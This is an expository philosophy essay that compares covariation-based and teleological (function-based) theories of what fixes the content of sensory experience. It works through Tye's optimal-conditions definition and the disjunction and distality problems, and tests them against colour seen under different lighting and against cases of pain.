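# What fixes the content of sensory experience: covariation under optimal conditions or teleological function

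## Why a theory of experience needs a tracking relation

Tracking representationalism is the view that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, and that an experience represents a feature of the world by tracking it, roughly as a thermometer tracks temperature. William Lycan, Fred Dretske and Michael Tye developed the best-known versions in the 1990s. They wanted a physical account of consciousness but disagreed about which kind of tracking would supply one. Tye held that an inner state represents what would cause it under optimal conditions. Dretske held that what a state represents depends on its function, an idea Ruth Millikan had already used to build a general theory of mental content. The choice between covariation and function affects, for instance, whether a creature with no past could see anything.

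### From what it is like to what is represented

The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what it is like to have it, such as what it is like to taste sugar or to feel a twinge in one's foot. Mental states also have *content*, which means that they represent things as being a certain way. The belief that it is raining has the content that it is raining, so it is true if it is raining and false if it is not. According to representationalism, as Bourget and Mendelovici (2013) state it in *Tracking representationalism*, having an experience with a certain phenomenal character just is representing something, perhaps in a special manner. What is represented in this way is the experience's *phenomenal content*.

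One reason to believe this is the puzzle of after-images. *Representational Theories of Consciousness* (2000), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Bertie, who sees a green after-image when a flash bulb goes off. Nothing in the room is green, and presumably nothing in Bertie's brain is either. If something is nevertheless green, it seems uncomfortably non-physical. The representationalist replies that Bertie's experience wrongly represents a green blob at a certain spot in the room. No such blob exists, just as no winged horse exists when somebody believes in one.

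Pautz (2020), in *Representationalism About Consciousness*, makes a similar point with a hazy hallucination of a tiger. If the subject were aware of a tiger-like mental picture, the picture should have a definite number of stripes, which is hard to believe. A mental state can avoid this difficulty by representing a tiger as striped without representing how many stripes it has, just as one can believe that a crowd has gathered without believing that it has any particular number of members.

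The most famous argument for the view is the argument from transparency. In *The Intrinsic Quality of Experience*, Harman (1990) asked his readers to look at a tree and then turn their attention to their experience of it. He predicted that they would find only more features of the tree, including its position relative to them. In *Transparency, Qualia Realism and Representationalism*, Tye describes being transfixed by the blue of the Pacific at Santa Barbara and concludes that he was attending to a colour of the water, not to a quality of his own mind. He then needs two further hypotheses. If the qualities that one finds on looking inward are not qualities of the experience, they are plausibly qualities it represents. And if one can find no others, these are plausibly what fix the experience's phenomenal character.

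Tye's phrase "plausible hypothesis" is about the right strength. Amy Kind and Brian Loar, whose objections Bourget and Mendelovici report, think that, contrary to Harman's prediction, people can with some effort notice features of the experience itself. Blurry vision is the usual test case, since someone who takes off her glasses does not think that the objects around her have become blurry. Representationalists have answers (Tye's is that a blurry experience leaves the contours of things indeterminate), but their argument is an inference to the best explanation, so a better explanation could defeat it.

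Representation alone also can't explain experience. A person can say "red" aloud or send it in Morse code without making anything look red to anyone. Bourget and Mendelovici compare four states that all arguably represent pure red: seeing it, thinking about it, having a standing belief about it, and registering it unconsciously in early visual processing. Only the first has the character of seeing red. Dretske and Tye therefore add two conditions on *how* a conscious state represents.

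First, the state must represent nonconceptually, which rules out thoughts and beliefs. Dretske explains this as representation by an innate sensory system; Tye is less precise. Second, the state must be "poised", in Tye's term, to affect the systems that form beliefs and desires. This excludes the unnoticed states of early vision and Pautz's example of a single-celled organism with states that indicate light and dark. Few people would say such an organism has experiences, and on this view it has none, because it has no beliefs or desires for those states to affect.

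These further conditions distinguish conscious states from other states, but they don't explain why a given conscious state is an experience of red rather than green. The dispute between covariation and function is about what fixes that content, and the two sides could swap their further conditions without changing the dispute much.

### From representing to tracking

Representationalism alone replaces one mystery, how the firing of neurons could feel like anything, with another, how it could be *about* anything. The second step is to say that representing is, or derives from, a physical relation between inner states and features of the world. Such relations are common outside minds. For example, the number of rings in a stump varies with the age of the tree, and smoke occurs with fire. If representing consists in a relation of this kind, and if phenomenal character is a matter of representing,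 then phenomenal character has a place in the physical world.

Bourget and Mendelovici think the best argument for this second step is practical. Anyone who wants to predict which physical states go with which experiences (can a comatose patient feel pain? is there anything it is like to be an ant?) needs a rule for doing so. "Find out what the state tracks" is such a rule, and they find it hard even to formulate a general alternative, though they doubt whether this one works.

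The two steps are separable. David Papineau is a leading defender of function-based theories of content, yet he rejects representationalism about experience. In *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, he takes sensory experiences to be intrinsic states of people, with no essential relation to anything further. Tye has since given up the physical reduction. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism* (2023), he argues that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the smallest physical things and does not reduce to anything physical. The theory of optimal conditions still associated with him comes from his books of 1995 and 2000.

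Anyone who takes both steps is committed to the surprising claim that two people with exactly similar brains could differ in what their experiences are like, because what a brain state tracks depends partly on the person's surroundings. Pautz (2006), in *Sensory Awareness Is not a Wide Physical Relation*, calls a relation that allows this a "wide" physical relation. His two examples are Tye's covariation under optimal conditions and Dretske's biological function. Tye readily accepted the consequence, writing that neuroscientists who hope to find phenomenal character in the brain "are looking in the wrong place".

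Pautz thinks it is reasonable for neuroscientists to look in the brain for what determines the intensity of pain. Doubling the strength of an electric shock more than doubles the pain, so the intensity of pain is not proportional to the strength of the stimulus. It does increase linearly with the firing rate of neurons in many areas of the cortex. This strongly suggests that something inside the head helps determine how much a shock hurts. This is serious evidence against tracking representationalism, but if it succeeds, it refutes both Tye's and Dretske's views and so gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

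### A white wall under a red lamp

The simplest candidate for the physical relation is causation by itself, on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in this idea to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, and illustrates his point with a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph resembles Judy and Trudy equally well, but it is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. Causation can thus single out one object where resemblance cannot, and it is clearly a physical relation.

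Let R be the type of brain state that a woman with ordinary colour vision enters when she looks at a red wall in daylight. Red walls cause R, so R represents red. She then walks into a room where a red lamp lights a white wall and nothing else in view reveals the lamp. The wall reflects much the same light into her eyes as a red wall would, and she enters R again. We would naturally say that the wall looks red to her but isn't.

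The simple causal theorist cannot describe this as an illusion. Red walls and white walls under red light both cause R. If R represents whatever causes it, then R represents *red, or white under red light*. The wall in front of her is white and under red light, so on this theory her experience is accurate.

The same reasoning applies to every other cause of R. If a blow to the head or a dose of LSD also causes R, R's content expands to include that cause as another alternative. Whatever causes R is then part of what R represents, so R can never misrepresent. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, which Jerry Fodor made famous.

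A stricter wording does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a version on which a state represents a feature only if that feature *always* causes the state. One encounter with the red lamp would then stop R from representing red at all. Going by the most frequent cause does not help either. In the encyclopedia's example, Joan takes a small fox for a cat. Even if she lived where small foxes outnumber cats and made this mistake more often than not, she would be mistaken each time.

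The problem is worse for a representationalist about experience, because content is supposed to determine what the experience is like. A red wall in broad daylight would look the way it does because the experience represents *red, or white under red light*. If only actual causes count, the introduction of red lamps would have changed how red walls look in the sun. That is absurd, so a representationalist cannot put off specifying the tracking relation.

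*Covariance II*, a discussion of Fodor's theory, pairs the first difficulty with its converse. Some things that are not cats cause the mental symbol for cats, and some cats fail to cause it. Likewise, a red wall in a dark room causes no R in anyone. A satisfactory theory has to discount these misses as well as the false alarms.

### Conditions that fix content

In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) writes that every tracking theorist responds to this problem by separating the occurrences of a state that determine its content from those that do not. The first kind occur in what one may call *content-fixing conditions*. If these conditions include daylight but not the red lamp, then R represents red, and the woman in the lamp-lit room represents red while she faces something white. Error is possible because only some occurrences of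 a state determine its content, but the state has that content every time it occurs.

Fodor's own proposal distinguishes between causal connections rather than between conditions. He would say that white walls under red lamps cause R only because red walls do, whereas red walls would still cause R even if white walls under red lamps did not. R gets its content from the connection on which the others depend. Mendelovici uses "conditions" broadly enough to cover this proposal too, which is reasonable because Fodor also separates the causes that fix content from those that don't.

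It is much easier to say that good conditions must be distinguished from bad ones than to say how. One cannot define the good conditions as those in which R is correct, or as those in which R's representing red explains why only red things cause it, since correctness and representation are what the theory is supposed to explain. According to the encyclopedia's survey of causal theories, the recurring problem is that descriptions of the conditions presuppose meaning. Fodor raised a further worry. Even if R represents red in good light, it might represent something else in bad light. The theorist needs a reason to think that R represents the same thing in both.

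In perfect daylight, a red wall causes R by producing a pattern of stimulation on the retina. That pattern causes R as regularly as the wall does, so even optimal conditions don't determine which of the two R represents. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call this the distality problem and hold that any theory of mental content has to deal with it as well as with the disjunction problem.

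### What a heart is for

Function offers another way to draw the line, since biologists already distinguish what a thing does from what it is supposed to do. A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but pumping is the heart's function and making the noise is not. *Function and Teleology* sets out the usual explanation, which is historical. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped, which helps to explain why there are hearts today, and the noise came along with the pumping.

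A function of this sort is called a *selected function*. On Karen Neander's 1991 definition, the standard one for organs, an organ's function is roughly to do whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that led natural selection to favour the genes for it. Some philosophers think learning can also give a state a function, if it keeps the state in place because of what the state does.

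Selected functions appeal to theorists of content because a thing can have one and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because ancestral glands did so. A rival notion identifies a part's function with its contribution to the present workings of the larger system. This notion handles breakdown less well, because if functions are present capacities, a gland that loses the capacity also loses the function. Selection history provides a standard that a broken thing can still fall short of, and it does so without anyone having set that standard. This matters for the reduction because a standard set by a designer depends on an intention, which already has content. A trackpad, for example, has the function of moving a cursor because a designer intended it to.

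Tye holds that R represents red because, under optimal conditions, it would occur when, only when and because something red was there. Dretske and Millikan hold that R's content depends on what R, or the system that uses R, has the function of doing. Either account can treat the experience of the lamp-lit wall as an error. For Tye, the lamp takes the woman out of optimal conditions, while for Dretske, R has failed to perform its function. The two accounts are not entirely distinct, because Tye's also includes some teleology, as Mendelovici notes.

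## A ripe tomato in daylight: Tye's account of covariation under optimal conditions

The woman with ordinary colour vision now looks at a ripe tomato on a table in daylight and enters R, the same brain state that red walls produce in her. Tye's account of what R represents uses a definition from *Consciousness, Color, and Content* (2000), which Bourget and Mendelovici quote. A state S of a creature represents that P just in case, under optimal conditions, S would occur in the creature if and only if P were the case, and would occur because P was the case.

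"P" stands for a way things might be, such as there being something red in front of her, and not for *this tomato is red*. Tye holds that the content of experience is "abstract", meaning that it includes no particular object, so a hallucinated tomato could look exactly like a real one. The whole experience also represents a shape and a position. Bourget and Mendelovici mention a common way to handle such complexity, in which tracking fixes the content of simple representations and the content of complex ones is built from those. We therefore need to apply the definition only to R.

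### What each clause excludes

The definition is conditional, so it concerns what would happen, not what has happened. Suppose the woman had spent her life in a house lit only by red lamps. R could still represent red in her, as long as it would track red things if she went outside. This condition also rules out the false alarms and misses that were a problem for simpler causal theories.

The requirement that R occur *only if* P in optimal conditions excludes contents that are too specific. A red pepper in daylight puts her into R just as the tomato does, so R does not represent that there is a tomato on the table. She also needs concepts to recognise the tomato as a tomato.

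R must also occur *if* P, which excludes contents that are too general. In daylight, R occurs only when something coloured is in front of her, but a lime is coloured and doesn't produce R, so R does not represent merely that something is coloured. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict, because a tomato in a closed fridge is red and produces R in nobody. "Optimal conditions" must therefore cover more than good light. Her eyes must also be open and pointing the right way, with nothing blocking the view.

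The word *because* distinguishes between features that always occur together. In the comments on Martinez's blog post *Tye's new take on pain*, Pautz imagines a simple light detector that beeps at red things in a place where all red things happen to be radioactive. Its beeps covary with radioactivity as closely as with red. But if we removed the radioactive material from a red object without changing its colour, the detector would still beep, so it beeps because of the colour. By the same test, R would still represent red even if all red things were radioactive.

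### The lamp-lit wall again

When the woman is back in front of the white wall under the red lamp, what R represents still depends on what would happen in optimal conditions, such as daylight with a clear view. In those conditions, red surfaces would produce R because they are red, and white surfaces would not produce it. So R represents red, and her experience misrepresents the white wall, which looks to her the way a red wall looks in daylight.

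This is the right result, but "if and only if" is not enough to secure it. The content that caused trouble for the simple causal theory, *red, or white under red light*, causes trouble here too. Optimal conditions contain no red lamps, so nothing in them is white under red light, and whatever satisfies the disjunction is red. In optimal conditions, therefore, R would occur if and only if something was *red, or white under red light*, just as it would occur if and only if something was red. If R had the disjunctive content, her experience of the wall would be accurate after all. The right result therefore depends on whether R occurs because something is red or because it satisfies the disjunction.

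### Can a disjunction be a cause?

In *Ten Problems of Consciousness* (1995), Tye argued that it can't. Gray (2019) reports the argument in *On the Content and Character of Pain Experience*. A state might occur if and only if one or other of two properties is present, but on any given occasion it occurs because of one property or the other, never because of their disjunction, since only the separate properties have effects. In the case of the tomato, redness acts on the woman's eyes and "or white under red light" adds nothing, so only *red* satisfies the whole definition.

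Gray points out that Tye also needs this result because he wants to explain what an experience is like by what it represents. If one type of experience could equally well be said to represent either of two properties, that would undermine his explanation.

The argument fits the way we ordinarily talk about causes. If a cigarette started a fire, it would be odd to say that the fire started because there was a cigarette or a bolt of lightning. It's harder to say why in terms that a physical theory can use. Pautz's test was to remove one feature, keep the other and see whether the response persists. He explicitly allows the comparison case to fall outside the conditions the detector was built for. If we remove the red but keep the disjunction, by putting something white under a red lamp, R still occurs. By this reasoning, R was responding to the disjunction all along.

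Tye could answer that this requires changing both the tomato's colour and the lamp, and that if only the tomato's colour changed, R would go away. That seems a fair answer, but it relies on a judgement about which cases are close enough to the actual one to matter. Pautz also suspects that what counts as an explanation depends on people's interests and background knowledge. If so, using *because* would bring something mental back into a definition that was supposed to be physical.

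The argument may also exclude too much. A tomato and a red car can look exactly the same color even though their surfaces reflect different proportions of the light at many wavelengths. Redness then seems to be a long disjunction itself, made up of different ways of reflecting light. If disjunctions cause nothing, neither does redness. And since no single way of reflecting light is present whenever R occurs, R would represent nothing.

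The natural reply is that redness is a general property that all these surfaces share, and that general properties do cause things. A fuse blows because the current was above thirteen amps, whatever the exact figure. Redness plausibly works the same way. But Tye then needs a principle for telling a general property from a mere list, and it is not obvious that red surfaces have much in common physically apart from their effect on eyes like ours.

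### The light, the retina and the nerve

Red surfaces in daylight and white surfaces under a red lamp send the same light to the eye. The property of sending that light isn't a disjunction, so Tye's argument doesn't exclude it, and the distality problem returns. Pitt (2018) attributes the distality problem to "causal depth" and the disjunction problem to "causal spread".

The tomato reflects light, the light produces a pattern on the retina, the retina sends a signal along the optic nerve, and after further processing R occurs. P in Tye's definition could therefore also be *light of a certain composition is reaching her eyes*. In steady daylight, with a clear view of the tomato, R would occur if and only if such light reached her eyes, and because it did. The same is true of the retinal pattern and the nerve signal. All three covary with R even in the lamp-lit room, where the colour of the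 wall does not.

Tye can't accept retinal patterns as the contents of experience. If R represented the pattern on her retina, her experience of the lamp-lit wall would be accurate, so again it wouldn't count as an illusion. It would also be an experience of something in her own eye, which fits badly with the argument from transparency, according to which she experiences the red as on the surface of the tomato.

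Causes further back than the surface are less of a problem for Tye's account than the stages between the surface and R. The tomato is red because of a pigment that formed as it ripened, but the car is red because somebody painted it. No one such cause is present whenever R occurs, so the *only if* clause excludes them all.

Changes in daylight offer a partial solution. A tomato's colour stays the same all day, but the light it sends to the eye differs in composition between noon and late afternoon. The tomato still looks much the same red. If optimal conditions cover this whole range, no single kind of light or retinal pattern is present whenever R occurs. We could only list the different kinds of light or retinal patterns, and Tye's argument excludes such lists.

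If Tye can explain why redness is not a list too, this rules out the light and the retina as what R represents, but not later stages in the brain. Suppose that, after correcting for the afternoon light, the visual system always produces a signal N just before R, and that N causes R. Then R occurs if and only if N does, and because N does. N doesn't vary while R stays the same, so the definition can't exclude it.

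Gray runs into the same problem with pain. A candle held near someone's forearm hurts before it does any damage. The heat activates nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to unusually high-energy stimuli. Gray argues that the pain represents the extreme intensity of the heat, and then considers the rival suggestion that it represents the activation of the nociceptors. One of his replies is that choosing the near cause needs a reason when a suitable distant one is available. That's true, but choosing the distant cause needs a reason too, and Tye's definition doesn't contain one. Gray's other reply does provide a reason. On his view, a pain represents something as bad for us, and the activation of nociceptors isn't bad for us, since it protects us from things like candles. But seeing a tomato doesn't involve representing anything as bad for us, so this reply doesn't extend to colour.

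As it stands, the definition does not select the tomato's colour. Tye could add that a state represents the most distant cause that meets the other requirements. This would give the right answer for R, but it would be a stipulation, because nothing about covariation explains why distance should matter. He could instead appeal to the function of colour vision. Perhaps our ancestors benefited from knowing which fruit was ripe and had no use for knowledge of their own retinas.

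### The conditions that eyes were designed for

Tye's account of optimal conditions already makes such an appeal, though for a different purpose. His 1995 theory combined covariation with further requirements on conscious states, under the acronym PANIC (poised, abstract, nonconceptual, intentional content). In some earlier papers, as Martinez recalls, he wrote loosely of experiences "causally correlating with, or tracking, those features under optimal conditions". By 2000 he had the definition set out above and had tied the optimal conditions of evolved creatures to the design of their senses, with a separate clause for creatures with no history.

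The version that Brian Cutter and Tye published in 2011, in a paper on the painfulness of pain, is a little stronger. A state represents that P *in virtue of* the fact that, under optimal conditions, it occurs if and only if P and because P. The covariation therefore makes the state a representation, rather than merely accompanying the representing. Cutter and Tye define optimal conditions for vision as the sort in which the visual system was designed to operate, either by natural selection or by "analogous processes in the course of ontogenic development", meaning processes in the growth of the individual. They define them the same way for the other senses, including the sense of pain.

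This gives Tye a reason to count daylight as optimal and the red lamp as not optimal, without having to say that daylight is the condition in which R is correct. Our ancestors' colour vision evolved in sunlight, not under red lamps. It may also help with Fodor's worry that R might represent one thing in good light and another in bad light. Changing the light doesn't change the visual system's history, so the same conditions remain optimal.

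Martinez calls the result "a teleosemantics of sorts", a theory that derives content from teleological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* makes the more general point that causal theories that appeal to function blur the line between causal and teleological theories. This seems right about Tye. He describes his theory in terms of covariation, but it makes what an evolved creature's states represent depend on how natural selection shaped its ancestors. Dretske similarly holds that a state represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property, and that experiences get this function from evolution.

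Both accounts use function, but Dretske uses it to fix what a state represents, while Tye uses it only to fix which conditions are optimal. On Tye's account, what causes the state in those conditions fixes what it represents. Suppose a mutation gives a woman a new brain state that occurs in daylight if and only if, and because, she is looking at a shade of orange that nobody else can tell from neighbouring shades. Her visual system is working in the conditions it evolved to work in, so on Tye's account the new state represents that shade. No ancestor had such a state, so selection can't have favoured it for indicating anything. Dretske could agree that it represents the shade only if the function of the colour system as a whole somehow extends to the new state.

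Pautz gives another example of the same difference in his exchange with Martinez. Every fruit of a certain kind contains a chemical C, and most also contain a poison. A species evolves a taste that makes its members spit out anything containing C. The poison explains why the species has this taste, but C causes an animal to spit out a particular fruit, even a harmless one. On Tye's definition, the taste represents C. Someone who derives content from why selection favoured a response could say that it represents the poison. So covariation and function differ less than the two labels suggest, but accounts based on them can still assign different contents to the same experience.

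### Tye's later views

Tye revised his account of phenomenal character before he gave up the reduction. In *Consciousness Revisited* (2009), he identified the phenomenal character of an experience of red with the colour red itself, which is "out there in the world". In *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?* (2015), Speaks argues that this was the standard representationalist view in different terms.

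In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Tye gave up the reduction itself, the claim that representing the right things in the right way is all there is to being conscious. According to *Tye's Irreducible Consciousness*, an online profile from Closer To Truth, he argues that a creature is either conscious or not, with no borderline cases, whereas every physical property that might be consciousness does have borderline cases. Tye still holds that what an experience represents fixes what it is like, so his present view still needs a theory of what R represents.

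## Which conditions count as optimal: colour in changing light and pain in an injured arm

On Tye's definition, what R represents depends on which conditions are optimal. He needs a reason why daylight is optimal and the red lamp isn't, and critics of covariation theories doubt that anyone can give one without arguing in a circle.

### The circularity objection

The objection has five steps:

1. Tye's definition is supposed to explain what R represents, so he must be able to say which conditions are optimal without mentioning what R represents.
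2. In optimal conditions, R must occur only when what it represents is present. Otherwise the causes of its false alarms would become part of its content.
3. The only way to pick out such conditions is to say that R is accurate in them.
4. R is accurate when what it represents is present.
5. So Tye can't say which conditions are optimal without mentioning what R represents, and his definition explains nothing.

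Tye can hardly deny steps 1, 2 and 4, so he has to deny step 3. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, supports something like step 3 with an argument about belief. Suppose an Australian sees a bird on her lawn and thinks it is a magpie. It could be a currawong that she mistakes for a magpie because she believes that no currawongs live in Australia, or because the Pope has called it a magpie and she believes whatever he says. With suitable background beliefs, almost anything could make her think she was looking at a magpie. Conditions in which only a magpie could do so would have to exclude all such beliefs, and there are endlessly many. Boghossian finds it incredible that anyone could describe these conditions without mentioning beliefs or meanings.

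He adds that we could never recognise the right conditions even if we found them. To check that a physical condition rules out a certain belief, we would need to know what a person has to be like physically to have that belief. A theory of content is supposed to explain that, and even with a complete theory we could not check an endless list of beliefs.

This argument is strong for belief, but little of it carries over to colour experience. The woman in front of the lamp-lit wall can find out about the lamp, and the wall will still look red to her. Learning this changes her opinion of the wall but not R, so optimal conditions for R needn't exclude any particular beliefs. Pain depends more on belief, since a burn can hurt less if the patient expects a cream to numb it. But only some beliefs affect pain, whereas almost any belief could help produce a thought about magpies.

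Another of Boghossian's arguments does apply to the senses, but it is a less serious objection there. He imagines a substance, ABC, that differs from water only in ways that show up inside black holes, where no human could survive to notice them. In any conditions we could reach, ABC would make us think the same things as water does. A covariation theory therefore implies that our word "water" applies to both, and Boghossian thinks this is wrong because "water" names a single natural kind. But if water and ABC taste the same to everybody in all conditions that anyone could survive, a representationalist can say that the taste represents something the two have in common.

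Fodor's main complaint, as Boghossian reports it, is that thoughts cause other thoughts. Someone thinking about horses may go on to think about cows, though no cow caused the thought and nothing has gone wrong with her mind. Visual imagery raises a similar difficulty for R. If picturing a tomato involves the same brain state as seeing one, R can occur in a healthy person in broad daylight with nothing red in view. Tye could reply that conditions are optimal for R only while signals from the eyes are driving the visual system. This condition is physical, so he can state it without circularity.

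In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins raises a different worry about Fodor's view. Fodor thought that a theory of content requires only that some mechanism reliably connect, say, cats with thoughts about cats, and that the theory doesn't have to describe how the mechanism works. Cummins replies that this requirement is far too easy to satisfy. We can find one occasion on which a cat made somebody think of a cat, call whatever mechanism was at work M, and talk about what M would do in similar circumstances. This avoids any mention of meaning but explains nothing. Cummins compares it to defining caloric, the fluid that supposedly makes things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove.

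Cummins also argues that such mechanisms work by drawing inferences from stored knowledge, so they already represent things. This part of the argument does seem to apply to colour vision. A tomato looks much the same at noon and in the late afternoon, and the usual explanation is that the visual system estimates the colour of the light and allows for it. An estimate is a representation, so representation helps to explain why R covaries with red. Tye's best answer is probably that the states that estimate the light get their own content by covarying with it. The explanation can then go back, stage by stage, to receptor cells that estimate nothing. It is much less clear that the knowledge we use to recognise cats could be explained in this way.

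The caloric comparison is harder to answer. Tye could list the optimal conditions as midday light, open eyes and a clear view. Nothing on that list is mental, so step 3 is, strictly speaking, false. But someone could equally well list a red lamp, open eyes and a clear view. Tye needs a reason to prefer his list, and the reason can't be that R is accurate in midday light.

### A street at noon, at dusk and under a sodium lamp

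A red car and a white van are parked on a street. At noon, the car causes R in a woman who walks past, and the van looks white to her. At dusk there is too little light for her cones, the receptors that make colour vision possible. Her rods, which work in dim light but can't tell colours apart, take over. The car now looks almost black, and R does not occur. Later a low-pressure sodium lamp comes on. Nearly all of its light has a wavelength of about 589 nanometres, so surfaces differ only in how much of that light they reflect. The car looks a dull brown. The van looks yellowish, because it puts her into Y, the state that lemons cause in daylight.

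We would ordinarily say that the van only looks yellow and that the car is still red at dusk, though she can't see that it is. To get these results, Tye has to count noon as optimal for colour vision and exclude dusk and the lamp.

Defining optimal conditions as the usual ones isn't circular, since we can count how often someone sees things in each kind of light. It gives the right answer for most people, but it seems to fail for people who usually see things under lighting that distorts colour. Suppose the woman becomes a night guard at a depot with sodium lamps and sleeps through the day, so she rarely sees anything in daylight. Pale crates of any colour now put her into Y, and Y would therefore come to represent *pale*. Since content determines what an experience is like, a lemon at noon would then look different to her than it did before she changed jobs, which surely wouldn't happen.

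We could count over the whole species instead of one person, but the same thing would happen if everyone moved into sodium-lit shelters. Speaks (2009), in *Inverted earth*, describes Tye's 1995 theory as mixed, with evolutionary history fixing content for creatures like us. Normal conditions in the present environment might then fix content only for a creature without that history.

Or perhaps conditions are optimal when nothing interferes with seeing. Tinted glasses interfere, and we see colours better without them. The sodium lamp less obviously interferes, because without it the guard would see nothing. At dusk nothing has been added to the scene that we could remove. Even the light at noon has passed through air that scatters some of the blue out of the sunbeam. To say that the lamp interferes and the air doesn't, we need to know what they would be interfering with. If it is R's being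 caused by what it represents, the definition is circular again. If it is the proper working of colour vision, we need an account of how colour vision is supposed to work, which is a question about function.

A third proposal is that conditions are optimal for a state when being in that state helps the creature flourish. This at least gives a reason why some conditions matter more than others, since animals depend on their senses to survive. R helps a fruit-eater find ripe fruit at noon, but it can't help at dusk, when it doesn't occur. However, Y may help the guard a great deal under the lamp. If her job is to move the pale crates and leave the dark ones, Y leads her to the right crates every time. The lamp would then be optimal for Y, and Y would again represent *pale*.

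The conditions that help an organism flourish are also not always those in which its experience is accurate. People with severe wounds sometimes feel no pain until they reach safety, which probably helps them get there. If escaping from danger counts as an optimal condition for pain because it is so useful to feel none then, bodily damage can occur without pain in optimal conditions, and pain can't represent damage. According to Boghossian, Fodor similarly objects that theories that appeal to natural selection assume that selection never favours a mechanism for hiding the truth.

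The remaining option is Cutter and Tye's own proposal that optimal conditions are the kind a sense was selected to work in. This excludes both the red lamp and the sodium lamp. Sodium lamps did not exist before the twentieth century, so they are not optimal for anyone, however long she works under them and however well she does her job. The appeal to selection also explains why daylight should be preferred, which a bare list of optimal conditions does not.

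Dusk is a harder case because the human visual system evolved to work then too, which is why we have rods. If dusk counts as optimal, the red car is present in optimal conditions but R does not occur, so R doesn't covary with red. Across noon and dusk, R covaries with *red and brightly lit*. On Tye's definition, R would therefore represent that combination, and seeing something as red would partly consist in seeing it as brightly lit.

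Tye can avoid this by considering the cones and the parts of the brain that use their signals, rather than the visual system as a whole. Selection presumably favoured them for what they do in bright light. That seems reasonable, but the account then depends not only on where our ancestors lived, but also on how we divide the visual system into parts and what selection favoured each part for.

### A candle under the forearm

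*Pain and representation* names David Armstrong and George Pitcher as the most important early defenders of the view that pains represent. They held that pain is a form of perception, and their followers usually say that a pain represents a disturbance with certain features at a certain place in the body. Cutter and Tye agree, and say that a pain in the forearm is normally caused by tissue damage or disturbance there, so by Tye's definition the pain represents that damage or disturbance.

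Gray's candle, which hurts before it does any damage, is a problem for them. Heat usually begins to hurt healthy skin at around 43 to 45 degrees Celsius, when it activates the nociceptors. Skin at the lower end of that range can take hours to burn. The arm is healthy, and our ancestors, who had fires, must often have been in this situation, so conditions seem optimal. Yet there is pain without damage, which is why Gray takes the pain to represent the heat's intensity rather than damage.

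Cutter and Tye use the phrase "damage or disturbance", and heat may disturb tissue before it damages it. Gray takes the phrase as a sign that they aren't sure which property they mean. They can't mean the disjunction, because Tye has argued that disjunctions cause nothing. Gray also cites evidence that nociceptors respond directly to heat, without any prior change in the tissue. He adds that pain is more useful while one can still move one's arm away than after the harm has been done. That is plausible, but it concerns pain's function rather than what pain covaries with.

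Suppose the candle stays there too long. The heat burns the skin and injures some of its nociceptors, and the arm keeps hurting after the candle is gone. Cutter and Tye can say that this pain is accurate, since the arm is damaged. Gray replies that a damaged body is hardly in optimal condition for sensing. A blow to the eye can make someone see stars, and injury to the ear can cause ringing. We don't think these experiences represent the injured eye or ear, although we can infer from them that something is wrong. On Gray's view, we infer the burn from the pain in the same way, and the pain itself misrepresents because it represents intense heat that is no longer there.

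The comparison with the eye is not entirely fair. Eyes evolved to work when they are intact, but the pain system evolved in animals that were often injured, and it may have evolved partly to make them rest a wounded leg. So the damage to the arm doesn't show that conditions aren't optimal for pain. The damage to the nociceptors is a better reason to think they aren't, because the pain system can't be expected to work properly when its own detectors are injured.

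Even here, Gray suggests, Cutter and Tye could reply that injured nociceptors might have evolved as a way of signalling damage. He doubts this because cancer can cause pain by injuring nociceptors even though the sufferer can do nothing useful in response. In his view such pain is part of the damage and not a response to it. It's hard to know how far to generalise from this case, since pain that didn't help an ancestor with a tumour could still have helped one with a burn.

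### A sprained ankle

Gray accepts that much of the pain that follows an injury helps the body to recover. When someone sprains an ankle, proteins bind to the endings of its nociceptors. This doesn't activate the nociceptors, but it lowers their thresholds, so a normally harmless stimulus can now activate them. (Sunburn has the same effect, which is why a comfortably warm shower can become painful.) The ankle then hurts when the person puts weight on it. According to Gray, the damage makes this pain possible, but the weight causes the pain and is what it represents.

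This explains why different pains require different responses. If standing on the ankle hurts, she should take her weight off it, and if someone else's touch hurts, she should pull the ankle away. If the pain represented only the damaged ligament, she could not tell from it which to do. Some sprains also ache continuously, whatever the person does. Gray suggests that swelling may be pressing on the nociceptors and that this ache is a mere side effect of healing.

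But her ordinary weight is not an extremely intense stimulus. She stood on the same ankle yesterday and felt no pain. If healing is one of the optimal conditions for pain, a moderate stimulus can cause pain under optimal conditions, so pain doesn't represent extreme intensity. If healing isn't one of them, her pain misrepresents her weight as extreme while making her do what the ankle needs. Gray doesn't want to say that. He says that her weight counts as too intense *for her* while the ankle heals, and he allows in a note that one might then be unable to separate intensity from badness. In both healthy and healing ankles, pain seems to covary with the stimulus being bad for the ankle at the time.

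### Representing something as bad

Cutter and Tye also think that pains represent badness, but for a different reason. They want to explain why pain is unpleasant, which the location and physical type of an injury don't seem to do. They therefore say that a pain represents a bodily disturbance as bad for the person to some degree, meaning that it is apt to harm her. A disturbance is apt to harm her if it tends to stop her body, or part of it, from performing its function. So on Tye's definition, the brain state must occur *because* the disturbance is apt to harm her.

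In the comments on Martinez's post, Pautz argues that the harm an injury usually does explains why a response to it evolved, but not why the response occurs on a given day. Suppose that a certain small lesion is usually a little harmful and puts people into F, a state that makes them mildly protective of the spot. One day a man with such a lesion comes across bacteria that are likely to infect it, so the lesion is now very dangerous. He still goes into F, and he would have done so even if the lesion had happened to be harmless. As in Pautz's example of the poisonous fruit, the usual harm doesn't explain why the response occurs that day.

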